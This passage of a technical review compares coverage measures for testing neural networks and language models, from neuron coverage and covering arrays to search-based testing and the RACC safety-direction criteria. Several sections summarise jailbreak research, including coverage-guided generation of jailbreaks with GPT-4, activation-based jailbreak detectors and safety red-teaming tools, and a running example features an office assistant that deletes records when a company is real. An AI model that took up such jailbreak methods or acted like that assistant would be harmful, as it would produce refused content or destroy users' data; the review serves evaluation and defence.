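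But the new suite is also twice as large, and half its texts contain odd spellings or word choices. Either could raise coverage even if the model got everything right. So Ren and colleagues made another 5,000 texts with similar edits, keeping only edits that did not change the model's answer. The table gives the results for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes Llama and most chatbots.

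| Criterion | Rise from harmless edits (percentage points) | Rise from edits that cause errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| K-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Almost all of the rise in boundary coverage came from adding unusual text. Across all criteria and model types, Ren and colleagues report that the erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. They also give a figure of 0.28%, and the entries in their table average 0.23 percentage points. Harmless edits alone produced about 95% of the total rise.

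The small difference is probably not due to chance, since it was statistically significant in 16 of 26 comparisons. Neuron coverage in the first row rose more than twice as much for errors, but that gap almost disappeared on the other two types of transformer. It is also unclear whether the errors themselves explain the remaining difference. An attack keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes, so the adversarial texts may contain heavier edits than the harmless ones.

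Kim and colleagues rightly argued in work on images that a good coverage measure need not give a suite a higher score because it contains errors. One could defend neuron coverage on the same grounds, but testers want high coverage because they expect it to expose more faults. If typos that the model handles correctly produce 95% of the same rise, testers can learn very little about faults from a rise in coverage.

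The original version of NLC fell on every model and with every attack when Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts, although adversarial images had raised it sharply in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The edited copies probably reduced the spread that NLC measures.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage did much better at ranking suites by variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with two suites made by repeatedly editing a small subset of them, one the same size as the real set and one larger. They expected the real texts to score highest and the smaller edited suite lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, settings and model on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarising.

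The three suites for category diversity were 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations.

Part of each ranking only tests whether a larger suite scores higher, which is little evidence about variety. Comparisons between suites of equal size are more informative, and they support coverage even more strongly. On the classification tasks, the 5,000 real texts scored above the 5,000 edited ones in 30 of 33 configurations and tied in the other three, where neuron coverage had already reached 99% or more. The category test doesn't use copies, so it also avoids Kim and colleagues' objection that noisy copies may be diverse in how the network processes them.

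But an evaluator usually has only one suite and no richer one to compare it with. On T5, with a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 texts from one class covered 98.6% of the neurons, and the 5,000 from two classes covered 99.1%. As with the single-class image suite, an evaluator who saw only the first figure could not tell that a category was missing. If the texts have category labels, the evaluator can count the categories instead. Ren and colleagues did not compare neuron coverage with diversity measures computed from the text alone, so it's unclear how much looking inside the model adds.

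The evidence is better for using coverage to remove near-duplicates. Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, adapted k-multisection coverage to BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They counted only the activations for words and pairs of words that mattered to the model's predictions. They started with suites of 1,500 tests generated from templates and discarded every test that did not add coverage. The suites shrank by 64% on average, and failure detection improved by 13%. Deleting tests at random would have left the share of failing tests roughly unchanged, so choosing tests by coverage helped.

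### Using coverage to search for failures

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide fuzzing. Their program started from 1,000 texts and made random edits, such as replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense. Each strategy produced 10,000 new texts.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Time for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (random edits) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
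| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Using all three criteria raised the share of adversarial texts by 4.56 percentage points, 29% more than random edits found. Using neuron coverage alone yielded 15 more adversarial texts, which could easily be chance.

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) got larger gains in *LeCov* with criteria they designed for language models. One of these counts a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold at any step while the model writes its answer. On a set of factual questions, 86% of the tests generated under this criterion led the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to give an untruthful answer, compared with 60% when the program chose at random which tests to keep for further editing. However, some edits deleted, inserted or swapped words at random, so some questions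 may no longer have made sense. A wrong answer to such a question isn't much of a failure. Ren and colleagues avoided swapping words for this reason.

Zhou and colleagues ran a trial with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content that it would normally refuse to produce. Starting from five jailbreaks, they had GPT-4 write new versions over five rounds, each time continuing from the version that added the most coverage. The fifth round produced 32 successful jailbreaks, compared with 12 when they picked versions at random. Five starting prompts and one target model are too few to settle much, but the experiment counts successful jailbreaks, which are the kind of failure that safety evaluators care about.

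### Recognising a jailbreak is not measuring a gap

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment tested whether jailbreaks activate different neurons from ordinary queries. They began with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 paraphrases of those queries, 500 plainly worded harmful requests, or 500 jailbreaks. The table shows how much neuron coverage in the attention layers grew, relative to its starting value.

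| Model | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.9% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Pythia-12B | 4.8% | 7.5% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 2.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

Jailbreaks clearly activate neurons that ordinary queries don't, but these neurons may not be related to the harmful behaviour. Pythia shows the largest effect, even though neither it nor OPT has had safety training, so a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome in either model. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a long template, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates may explain part of the gap in these two models. The experiment has no control equivalent to the harmless typos. Putting a request for a bread recipe into the same templates might raise coverage just as much.

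Zhou and colleagues then built a jailbreak detector. For each query, they counted the active neurons in the attention layer of every block, which gives 12 numbers for OPT-125M. They trained a small network on 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 jailbreaks to classify queries from these counts. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% over three models and six sets of queries. The detector also worked on some kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data, although its accuracy on one of them fell to 77% for Pythia.

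High accuracy on familiar kinds of input can be misleading. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on language models' activations to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections but fell sharply on malicious prompts from other collections, in one case from 99.6% to 13.0% on Llama 3.1 70B. The classifiers had largely learned the prompts' wording. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of a request with something innocent, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the classifiers still labelled most of the prompts malicious. Zhou and colleagues' detector did better on new data, but several of its test sets consisted of jailbreaks built from templates, so it could also be relying on style.

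Even a perfect detector would not measure coverage. It classifies one prompt at a time as one of two known kinds, after training on thousands of examples of each. A coverage measure has to identify what a whole suite is missing, without examples of the missing situations. The detector's output for a prompt does not depend on what else is in the suite. It uses the number of active neurons, not which neurons they are, and does not track which neurons the suite has left inactive.

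The office assistant deletes records only when the company is real, but every company in the 12 test prompts is invented. A perfect jailbreak detector would correctly label all 12 prompts as ordinary queries. The evaluator couldn't tell from these labels that the suite lacks prompts about real companies, because the detector would label those as ordinary too.

### The case for a cheap diversity check

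Ren and colleagues describe the signals from neuron coverage as weak but in the right direction. They suggest keeping it as a supplement to other methods and using several criteria together. For example, if there is only enough money to label part of a large collection of texts by hand, coverage could help pick a varied and balanced subset. It could also help select data for further training.

In the fuzzing experiment, guidance by all three criteria took 265 seconds on classification tasks and 7,702 seconds (over two hours) on translation and summarising. On the latter tasks, it increased the average drop in BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text, from 7.11% to 10.65%. Ren and colleagues consider these times practical and note that better hardware or larger batches would reduce them.

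However, their comparison gives each strategy the same number of texts rather than the same amount of time. At the success rate of random edits, finding 2,045 adversarial texts would take about 12,900 attempts instead of 10,000. A program that could make and check 11 texts per second would finish the extra 2,900 attempts in the 265 seconds spent on guidance. This speed seems modest for small classifiers on a modern GPU, but Ren and colleagues don't report how long random edits took, so it isn't clear which approach is faster.

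Scoring an existing suite is much less work than guiding a search. Plain neuron coverage needs only its yes-or-no entries, which a tester can update while the evaluation runs, without storing terabytes of activations. However, it reaches its ceiling more easily than any other criterion. Causal coverage and the two criteria for extreme outputs ranked the suites correctly on every model, but they are harder to use. The criteria for extreme outputs require neuron ranges that are impractical to obtain for a general-purpose model, and Zhou and colleagues put the running time of causal coverage at hundreds of times that of neuron coverage.

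Ren and colleagues found no sign that the criteria work less well as models grow from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, though many current models are far larger. Because the computation grows with the number and width of the layers, they suggest measuring only selected layers or tokens in very large models. Someone would first have to find out which layers or tokens can be left out without hiding gaps in a suite.

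## Covering arrays over human-chosen factors

Ren and colleagues left out the criteria that count combinations of neurons because a large model has too many combinations. Testers of ordinary software had the same problem with combinations of inputs and settings. To keep the number of tests small, they list the factors that might matter and build a covering array over them. This method needs no access to the program's internals.

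### Four tests instead of eight

Suppose an evaluator varies three factors of a prompt, each with two values. The full grid has eight cells, but this covering array needs only four tests to include every combination of values of any two factors:

| Test | Tone | Spelling | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polite | correct | English |
| 2 | polite | typos | Spanish |
| 3 | rude | correct | Spanish |
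| 4 | rude | typos | English |

Any two of the three columns contain all four possible combinations. The three pairs of factors have 12 combinations in total and each test covers three, so any plan needs at least four tests.

Sarkar and Colbourn (2018) give the general definition in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*. A covering array $\text{CA}(N;t,k,v)$ is a table with $N$ rows and $k$ columns in which every entry is one of $v$ values. For any $t$ columns, each of the $v^t$ possible combinations of values appears in at least one row. The rows are tests, the columns are factors, and $t$ is the strength of the array. The table above is a $\text{CA}(4;2,3,2)$. Testers call an array of strength 2 pairwise, and an array with $t=k$ is the full grid.

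The number of combinations to cover is

$$\binom{k}{t}v^t$$

Each row contains $\binom{k}{t}$ of them, so an array needs at least $v^t$ rows. Adding factors increases the number of rows surprisingly little. For two-valued factors and $t=2$, the smallest possible $N$ is the first one that satisfies

$$k\le\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$$

The right-hand side is 3 for $N=4$ and 126 for $N=10$. Ten tests can therefore cover all pairs of 126 factors, although the full grid has nearly $10^{38}$ cells.

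Raising the strength requires many more tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. An existing tool covers all pairs of values with 180 tests, but covering all combinations of four values might take 20,000.

A low-strength array saves money but may miss failures. The four tests above never combine a rude tone, typos and Spanish, so they would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present. The office assistant's failure also requires three conditions (a real company, high stakes and no review). Even if company names were on the list of factors, only an array of strength 3 or higher would be sure to include that combination.

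### Evidence from ordinary software

Testers accept this risk because most known software faults depend on only a few conditions. A typical example is a program that crashes only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a data management system that NASA was developing, and counted how many conditions had to hold for each fault to appear. According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a single value triggered 67% of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%.

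Other systems showed a similar pattern. In a study of recalled medical devices, tests of all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In an early version of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Sarkar and Colbourn summarise the evidence as showing that tests of all pairs detect about 70% of faults, tests of all triples detect 90%, and tests of all combinations of six detect all of them.

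These percentages vary a good deal between systems. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise tests found over 80% of the planning flaws but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* warns that pairwise tests may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more.

If no fault in a program needs more than $n$ values to trigger it, then testing all combinations of $n$ values is as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues add that each factor must have only a few distinct values and that the program's behaviour must not depend on complicated sequences of events. They also acknowledge that nobody can know $n$ in advance, and suggest estimating it from the failures of similar systems. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute where much of this research took place, likewise offers no guarantee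 of finding every defect.

The failure records are also limited to faults that somebody noticed and described. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. A fault that needs eight conditions would rarely occur and might never be recorded.

Still, coverage of combinations seems to be a useful measure for ordinary software. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

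### Do models also fail on few factors?

An evaluator who uses a low-strength array on an AI model assumes that its failures, too, depend on only a few of the listed factors. This assumption is less obvious for a model than for a program, because a programmer writes conditions one at a time and most of them involve only a few variables. A neural network has no such written conditions, and every word of a prompt can influence the same activations.

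In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) found some support for the assumption. They tested four vision models and one language model on inputs with up to four simultaneous changes, such as blur, brightness and zoom, each at five strengths. They trained a simple predictor on the results for one and two changes, then used it to estimate the models' accuracy under three or four. Averaged over groups of tests, the estimates were off by less than 7%.

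But this experiment is about average accuracy over a large set of inputs. A model's accuracy might fall predictably from 95% to 90% without anyone being able to predict which inputs it gets wrong. Individual failures matter in a safety evaluation, and a smooth average can hide them.

### Four hundred ways to alter a question

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran every combination of picture and question changes on individual inputs, so they could check exactly what a smaller test plan misses. They tested four open models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture in five ways (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typos, neighbouring-key errors, text-scanner errors, changes to spacing and punctuation, and changes to capitalisation). Each change came in four strengths, giving 20 altered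 pictures and 20 altered questions, which combine into 400 joint tests. Two annotators checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all kept their meaning.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the 1,500 questions correctly both in their original form and in all 40 tests with a single change, but it failed at least one joint test on 28.7% of those 540. The newer Qwen3-VL answered 658 questions correctly in the original and single-change tests, and failed at least one joint test on 25.8% of them. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question had mild scanner errors, but answered "brown" when the two changes were combined.

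Fewer than 0.6% of the joint answers were wrong, so averaging over all tests would have hidden the problem. An affected question failed only about seven of its 400 joint tests on average. When Wan and Wang reran the same tests, about 90% of the failures recurred, while fewer than 1% of matched passing tests turned into failures, so the original failures were mostly not random.

Wan and Wang applied a covering array by treating the grid as four factors: the kind and strength of the change to the picture, and the kind and strength of the change to the question. A pairwise array needs at least 25 tests, because the five kinds of picture change and five kinds of question change form 25 pairs, and 25 tests are enough. Wan and Wang built 64 such arrays and compared them with other ways of choosing 25 joint tests. The table gives the share of affected questions that each approach found.

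| Choice of 25 tests | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise array (average of 64) | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The arrays did better than random tests, but trying the strongest changes first did better still, and beat even the best of the 64 arrays on every model. All 64 arrays have 100% pairwise coverage, yet on Qwen2.5-VL the weakest found 41% of the affected questions and the best found 61%. The 25 tests with both changes at full strength, on the other hand, cover only 46 of the 121 possible pairs of values, or 38%, because they never use the lower strengths. (Some edits left a short question unchanged. In every approach, Wan and Wang skipped such duplicates and went on to the next test in line.)

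The arrays lag because covering every pair of values doesn't guarantee that a test will reveal a given failure. An array combines blur with neighbouring-key errors exactly once, at one of the 16 possible combinations of strengths. If a question fails only under mild blur with fairly strong key errors, a test must match both kinds and both strengths to reveal the failure, but the array guarantees a match on only two of those four values. The full-strength tests also combine each pair of kinds once, but at strengths more likely to cause an error. The learned order starts with the combinations on which other models failed most often.

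Whether a failure involves two factors or four depends partly on how people describe the input. If the altered picture were treated as a single factor with 20 values, and the altered question as another, every failure would involve only two factors, as in most of the software studies. But pairwise coverage would then require all 400 tests, so it wouldn't reduce the number of tests.

Testing only full-strength changes also misses failures that the full grid would catch. Among questions that passed all 25 full-strength tests, 14.1% failed another joint test on Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% on Qwen3-VL. A stronger change may not include the weaker one, since its typos may fall on different letters. Using the learned order requires someone to first run complete grids on other models. Wan and Wang put this at between 327,000 and 420,000 queries, compared with about 10,000 to 13,000 for screening a new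 model on 300 questions. The learned order therefore makes sense mainly for a developer who already has the results from earlier models.

The failures in this study are small models' wrong answers about everyday pictures. A covering array might do better on safety tests if harmful behaviour depends on fewer factors, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that it does.

### Searching for failures instead

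An evaluator without results from earlier models can use the outcome of each test on the current model to choose the next. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of search with coverage-based and random testing. The program starts with 20 random combinations of values for factors such as topic, politeness and rate of misspelling. One language model turns each combination into a prompt, and another scores the tested system's answer. The program then keeps the combinations that led to the worst answers, swaps values between them, changes a few values at random, and repeats the process.

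One of the baselines was *ASTRAL* (2025), which fills a grid of safety categories, writing styles and persuasion techniques. The grid is meant to balance the prompts, because existing collections of unsafe prompts covered some subjects far more than others. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes using the grid, with 14 safety categories, to test the model before its release.

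Sorokin and colleagues wanted to vary more factors than they could test with a full grid. Eight factors with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, and testing them all at five seconds each would take more than 20 days. So they also compared the search with a covering array of strength 4 and with random combinations. Each method had two hours per model on the safety test and three hours on the navigation tests.

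On the safety test of six language models, the search had on average 2.2 times the failure rate of the best baseline. The share of its tests that produced an unsafe answer ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B. ASTRAL beat both the strength-4 array and random testing on only two of the six models, so filling the grid brought little benefit.

The other two systems were in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, one built on public Yelp data and one developed by BMW. If a user asked for an Italian restaurant with a rating of at least 4, for example, recommending a Chinese restaurant could count as a failure. Across these systems, the search's tests exposed failures on average 2.5 times as often as the baselines' tests, at rates from 24% to 39% depending on the model. The search also clearly beat both baselines on BMW's assistant. An experienced tester at BMW recognised most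 of the nine types of failure the methods found, but two were new.

Sorokin and colleagues also grouped similar failures into clusters and measured how many clusters each method reached. The search did less well on this measure.

| System and model | Search | ASTRAL grid | Strength-4 array | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Safety, Mistral 7B | 82% | 58% | 90% | 92% |
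| Safety, DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 65% | 88% | 89% |
| Safety, Qwen | 86% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| Safety, GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Safety, GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Navigation (Yelp), Mistral 7B | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Navigation (Yelp), DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Navigation (Yelp), GPT-5-Chat | 96% | – | 88% | 87% |
| Navigation (BMW), GPT-5-Chat | 99% | – | 95% | 96% |

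On four of the six models in the safety test, random testing and the array both found fewer failures than the search did, but a wider variety of them. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to failures being easy to trigger on weaker models. That fits GPT-5-Chat, where the search did best, but DeepSeek-V3 is a large model and shows the same pattern as the small ones. The clusters contain only failures that at least one method found, so a kind of failure that all four missed would not lower any method's score.

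Two details of the design may favour the search. First, ASTRAL used its original factors while the other methods used a larger set, which may partly explain its poor results. Second, the search looks for answers that a judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores as unsafe, and the same judge determines which answers count as failures at the end. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, was 0.79 on labelled examples, where 1 is perfect, so some of the failures the search finds will be safe answers that the judge mislabelled.

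### What a passed array certifies

A defender of covering arrays could accept all these results and reply that an array serves a different purpose. When a model passes an array of strength 2, the evaluator can state exactly which combinations it has handled. A search, by contrast, concentrates its tests around earlier failures and may never test large parts of the grid, so if it stops finding failures, the evaluator can't tell whether none are left or the search got stuck. The evaluator could compute the pairwise coverage of the search's tests afterwards, but the search isn't designed to increase it.

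The array's certificate is weaker evidence for a language model than for an ordinary program. In an ordinary program, a fault that depends on two values will normally appear every time both are present, so one test is enough. Language models often choose their words partly at random. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that testing a combination once may therefore be inadequate. If a model fails on 10% of attempts at a prompt, a single test misses the failure nine times out of ten. The evaluator would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, so an array of 25 tests would require 725 attempts.

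Wording causes a similar problem. The combination "rude, with typos, in English" describes countless prompts, but the array contains only one or two of them. Software testers also group many values into one class, assuming the program treats them alike. Wan and Wang's results make that assumption doubtful for models, since moving a typo to another letter could change the model's answer.

For an evaluator who wants to find and fix as many failures as possible, the evidence favours search. An array is more useful for documenting what a suite has tried and making sure that a search hasn't missed whole topics. With enough budget for both, it seems sensible to run the array first and start the search from its results.

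### Factors that nobody listed

Neither method can deliberately vary a property that is missing from the list. If every prompt for the office assistant names an invented company, an array of any strength over setting, stakes and review will still pass the coverage check. Prompts written by a language model may happen to vary in other ways, but the coverage figure does not measure that variation.

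Cody and colleagues found this limit with a classifier trained on upright handwritten digits. When they tested it on rotated digits, its accuracy fell from 99% to 17% as the angle increased to 90 degrees. They described each image by simple factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, and how much ink it used. These factors hardly change when an image is rotated, and coverage based on them did not correlate with the classifier's errors.

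The result changed when Cody and colleagues added a factor that does depend on an image's angle. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it, divided its compressed representation into 25 regions, and used each image's region as the new factor. With this factor included, the share of value pairs from the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose steadily from 0% to 28% as accuracy fell. At 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% of images right when all their value pairs had occurred in training, but only 18% when at least one pair was new.

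This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to take coverage units from a network instead of a list. But Cody and colleagues already knew that rotation was the problem, and they added the regions to get a factor that depended on it. The autoencoder was also separate from the classifier, so its regions describe the images and not how the classifier processes them.

An unlisted factor, such as language, can reverse a result. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) studied the standing instructions of Claude Code, treating 22 removable blocks of text as factors that were either present or absent. Removing any one block of the English text made Claude Haiku 4.5 follow the instructions less well overall, but with a Spanish translation, removing most of the blocks made it follow them better. An evaluator could cover every pair of blocks in English and miss this reversal.

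Mason's study used only 22 handwritten test messages, with three trials of each, so the exact pattern may not replicate. Language is also an easy factor to think of, and *ASTRAL* suggests adding it to the grid because a model may be safe in one language and unsafe in another. Once somebody has named a factor, including it adds few tests, since a pairwise array for 126 two-valued factors needs only ten.

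### Applying the same idea to neurons

Neurons offer a list of units that nobody has to think up. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, applied covering-array coverage to them in a method called DeepCT. They treat each neuron in a layer as a factor with two values, on if its output is above zero and off otherwise. Here is their example with four tests and four neurons:

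| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | on | on |

Every neuron is on in some test and off in another, so both neuron coverage and two-sided coverage are 100%. But in every test, neurons 1 and 3 are in the same state, and so are neurons 2 and 4. No test shows what the network does when only one neuron in either pair is on.

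For a layer of $n$ neurons, DeepCT has two ways to measure such gaps. Sparse coverage counts only the groups of $t$ neurons for which every on/off combination has occurred:

$$\text{sparse}=\frac{\text{complete groups of } t \text{ neurons}}{\binom{n}{t}}$$

Dense coverage gives credit for each combination separately:

$$\text{dense}=\frac{\text{on/off combinations that occurred}}{2^t\binom{n}{t}}$$

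In the example with $t=2$, four of the six pairs are complete, so sparse coverage is 67%. Of the 24 combinations, 20 have occurred, so dense coverage is 83%. Sparse coverage with $t=1$ is the same as two-sided coverage. With $t=2$, it could reveal the clown with the red nose as a gap if the neurons for noses and for red are in the same layer.

Ma and colleagues tested DeepCT on two small digit classifiers, the first with three hidden layers and the second with five. They chose 50 digits for which 10,000 random alterations each had caused no errors. Those alterations had covered 2.28% of neuron pairs on the first network and 1.18% on the second. DeepCT used a mathematical solver to calculate small changes that would produce the missing combinations. It reached 93.6% sparse coverage on the first network and 97.8% on the second, and found errors for all 50 digits, using about 8,000 and 13,400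 tests per digit respectively.

The comparison is weaker evidence for covering combinations than it seems. Ma and colleagues chose digits on which random testing had already failed, so random testing was unlikely to do well. A solver can also find precise alterations that random noise would almost never produce, whatever the solver is targeting. To isolate the benefit of covering combinations, one would need to give the same solver other targets, such as single neurons, and compare the errors it finds.

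The number of combinations also grows quickly with the width of a layer.

| Neurons in the layer | On/off combinations of pairs | On/off combinations of triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 64 | 8,064 | 333,312 |
| 4,096 | 33.5 million | 92 billion |

In principle, a small number of tests can cover a large number of combinations. By the formula for pairwise arrays, 16 tests could cover all pairs of 4,096 two-valued factors. But while an evaluator can set the tone and language of a prompt independently, a network's neurons depend on the input and on one another, so someone has to find an input that produces each missing combination. Ma and colleagues doubted that their solver could do this for large networks, and Guo and colleagues also note that DeepCT takes a lot of computation on large models.

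Some combinations may be impossible. Neurons 1 and 3 in the example might agree on every input the network could receive. No test suite could then reach 100%, and the tester could not easily tell an impossible combination from a possible one that the tests missed. *RACC* counts pairs of safety directions instead of pairs of neurons, which leaves far fewer combinations to find and makes the missing ones easier to interpret.

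## Coverage by safety directions: the RACC criteria

Zeming Wei and colleagues at Peking University designed *RACC* (representation-aware coverage criteria) to measure how thoroughly a test suite probes a language model's resistance to jailbreaks. They argue that most of what neurons encode is unrelated to safety, so a measure that counts every neuron will mostly respond to irrelevant differences between prompts. RACC replaces a layer's thousands of neurons with 64 directions, which leaves only 2,016 pairs of directions to cover.

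The RACC criteria are meant to give a score that rises clearly when someone adds prompts that get harmful content out of the model, but barely rises when they add benign prompts or paraphrases of existing ones. "Safety risk" here means only that the model produces such content. The office assistant that deletes records is unsafe in a different way, since nobody asks it for anything harmful.

### From 100 harmful prompts to 64 directions

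RACC starts from a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues take these from the same benchmark as their test suites and prioritize prompts that succeeded as jailbreaks. They run the prompts through the model and record activations at four middle layers (15 to 18 of 32), because earlier studies found that middle layers carry a lot of information about meaning.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, then finds the directions along which the 100 prompts differ most. The first direction is the line along which their activations are most spread out. Each later direction has the widest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues keep the first 64 and give each prompt $x$ a score on every direction $j$:

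$$s_j(x)=v_j\cdot\bigl(h(x)-\mu\bigr)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for the prompt, $\mu$ is the average of those lists over the calibration set, and $v_j$ is the unit vector along the direction. A prompt that scores zero matches the calibration set's average along that direction. Coverage is computed at each of the four layers, and the results are averaged.

PCA uses no labels, so someone has to read the prompts to see what a direction tracks. In Vicuna, the prompts with the highest scores on the first direction were about deception, such as fake news and manipulated reviews, and came from two of the benchmark's categories, "harmful" and "unethical". Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions can pick up concepts that span more than one human-defined category. Other directions in Vicuna seemed to track workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm.

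### Six ways to count

Safety feature coverage (SFC) is the share of the $n$ directions on which at least one test scores above a threshold $\varepsilon_1$:

$$\text{SFC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{j: s_j(x)>\varepsilon_1\text{ for some }x\in T\}\right|}{n}$$

Pairwise coverage (PCC) is the share of pairs of directions on which a single test scores above a threshold $\varepsilon_2$ on both:

$$\text{PCC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{\{i,j\}: s_i(x)>\varepsilon_2\text{ and }s_j(x)>\varepsilon_2\text{ for some }x\in T\}\right|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

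The usual settings are $n=64$, $\varepsilon_1=5$ and $\varepsilon_2=2.5$. Cluster coverage (SCC) uses $M=32$ groups of similar scores, worked out in advance from the calibration data. If $c(x)$ is the cluster whose centre lies nearest to test $x$, then

$$\text{SCC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{c(x):x\in T\}\right|}{M}$$

Suppose there are only two directions, for deception and harassment, and three clusters, with centres at A = (6, 0), B = (3, 3) and C = (0, −7). The suite has three tests:

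| Test | Deception score | Harassment score | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | B |

Deception is the only direction on which any test scores above 5, so SFC is 1/2, or 50%. Test 3 scores above 2.5 on both directions, so it covers the only pair of directions and PCC is 100%. No test is nearest to C, so SCC is 2/3, or 67%.

The other three criteria are variations on these. Top-k coverage counts the directions that are among the two highest-scoring for at least one test. Intensity coverage splits the range of scores on each direction into ten bins and counts the bins reached, much like k-multisection coverage for neurons. Boundary coverage counts the clusters with at least one test far from their centre, since such tests fall in the sparse regions between clusters.

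A single prompt can cover many units. One request about manipulating share prices scored above 5 on 14 of the 64 directions. Another prompt scored above 2.5 on 24 directions, so it covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs of directions.

### Adding benign prompts, paraphrases and jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues tested the criteria on three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. They used two benchmarks of harmful prompts, SorryBench, with over 400 prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, with thousands in 10 categories. From each benchmark they drew a plain suite and extended it in four ways, adding the same number of prompts each time. The added prompts were randomly chosen harmful prompts, paraphrases of prompts already in the suite, benign instructions from the Alpaca collection, or successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts from the rest of the benchmark that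 the model answered without refusing.

The baseline was the average of five neuron-level criteria that Zhou and colleagues had found workable on language models. The table shows how much each score rose relative to its value for the plain suite, averaged over the three models.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
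| Further harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Benign prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

Adding benign prompts barely changed RACC's average, but it raised the neuron-level average more than anything else did. Wei and colleagues also built suites of equal size by replacing some of the harmful prompts. Replacing them with benign prompts lowered RACC's average by 4.90% on SorryBench and 9.57% on ORBench, but raised the neuron-level average by 16.76% and 30.35%, respectively. RACC would therefore be more useful to an evaluator who wants to know how well a suite covers harmful requests.

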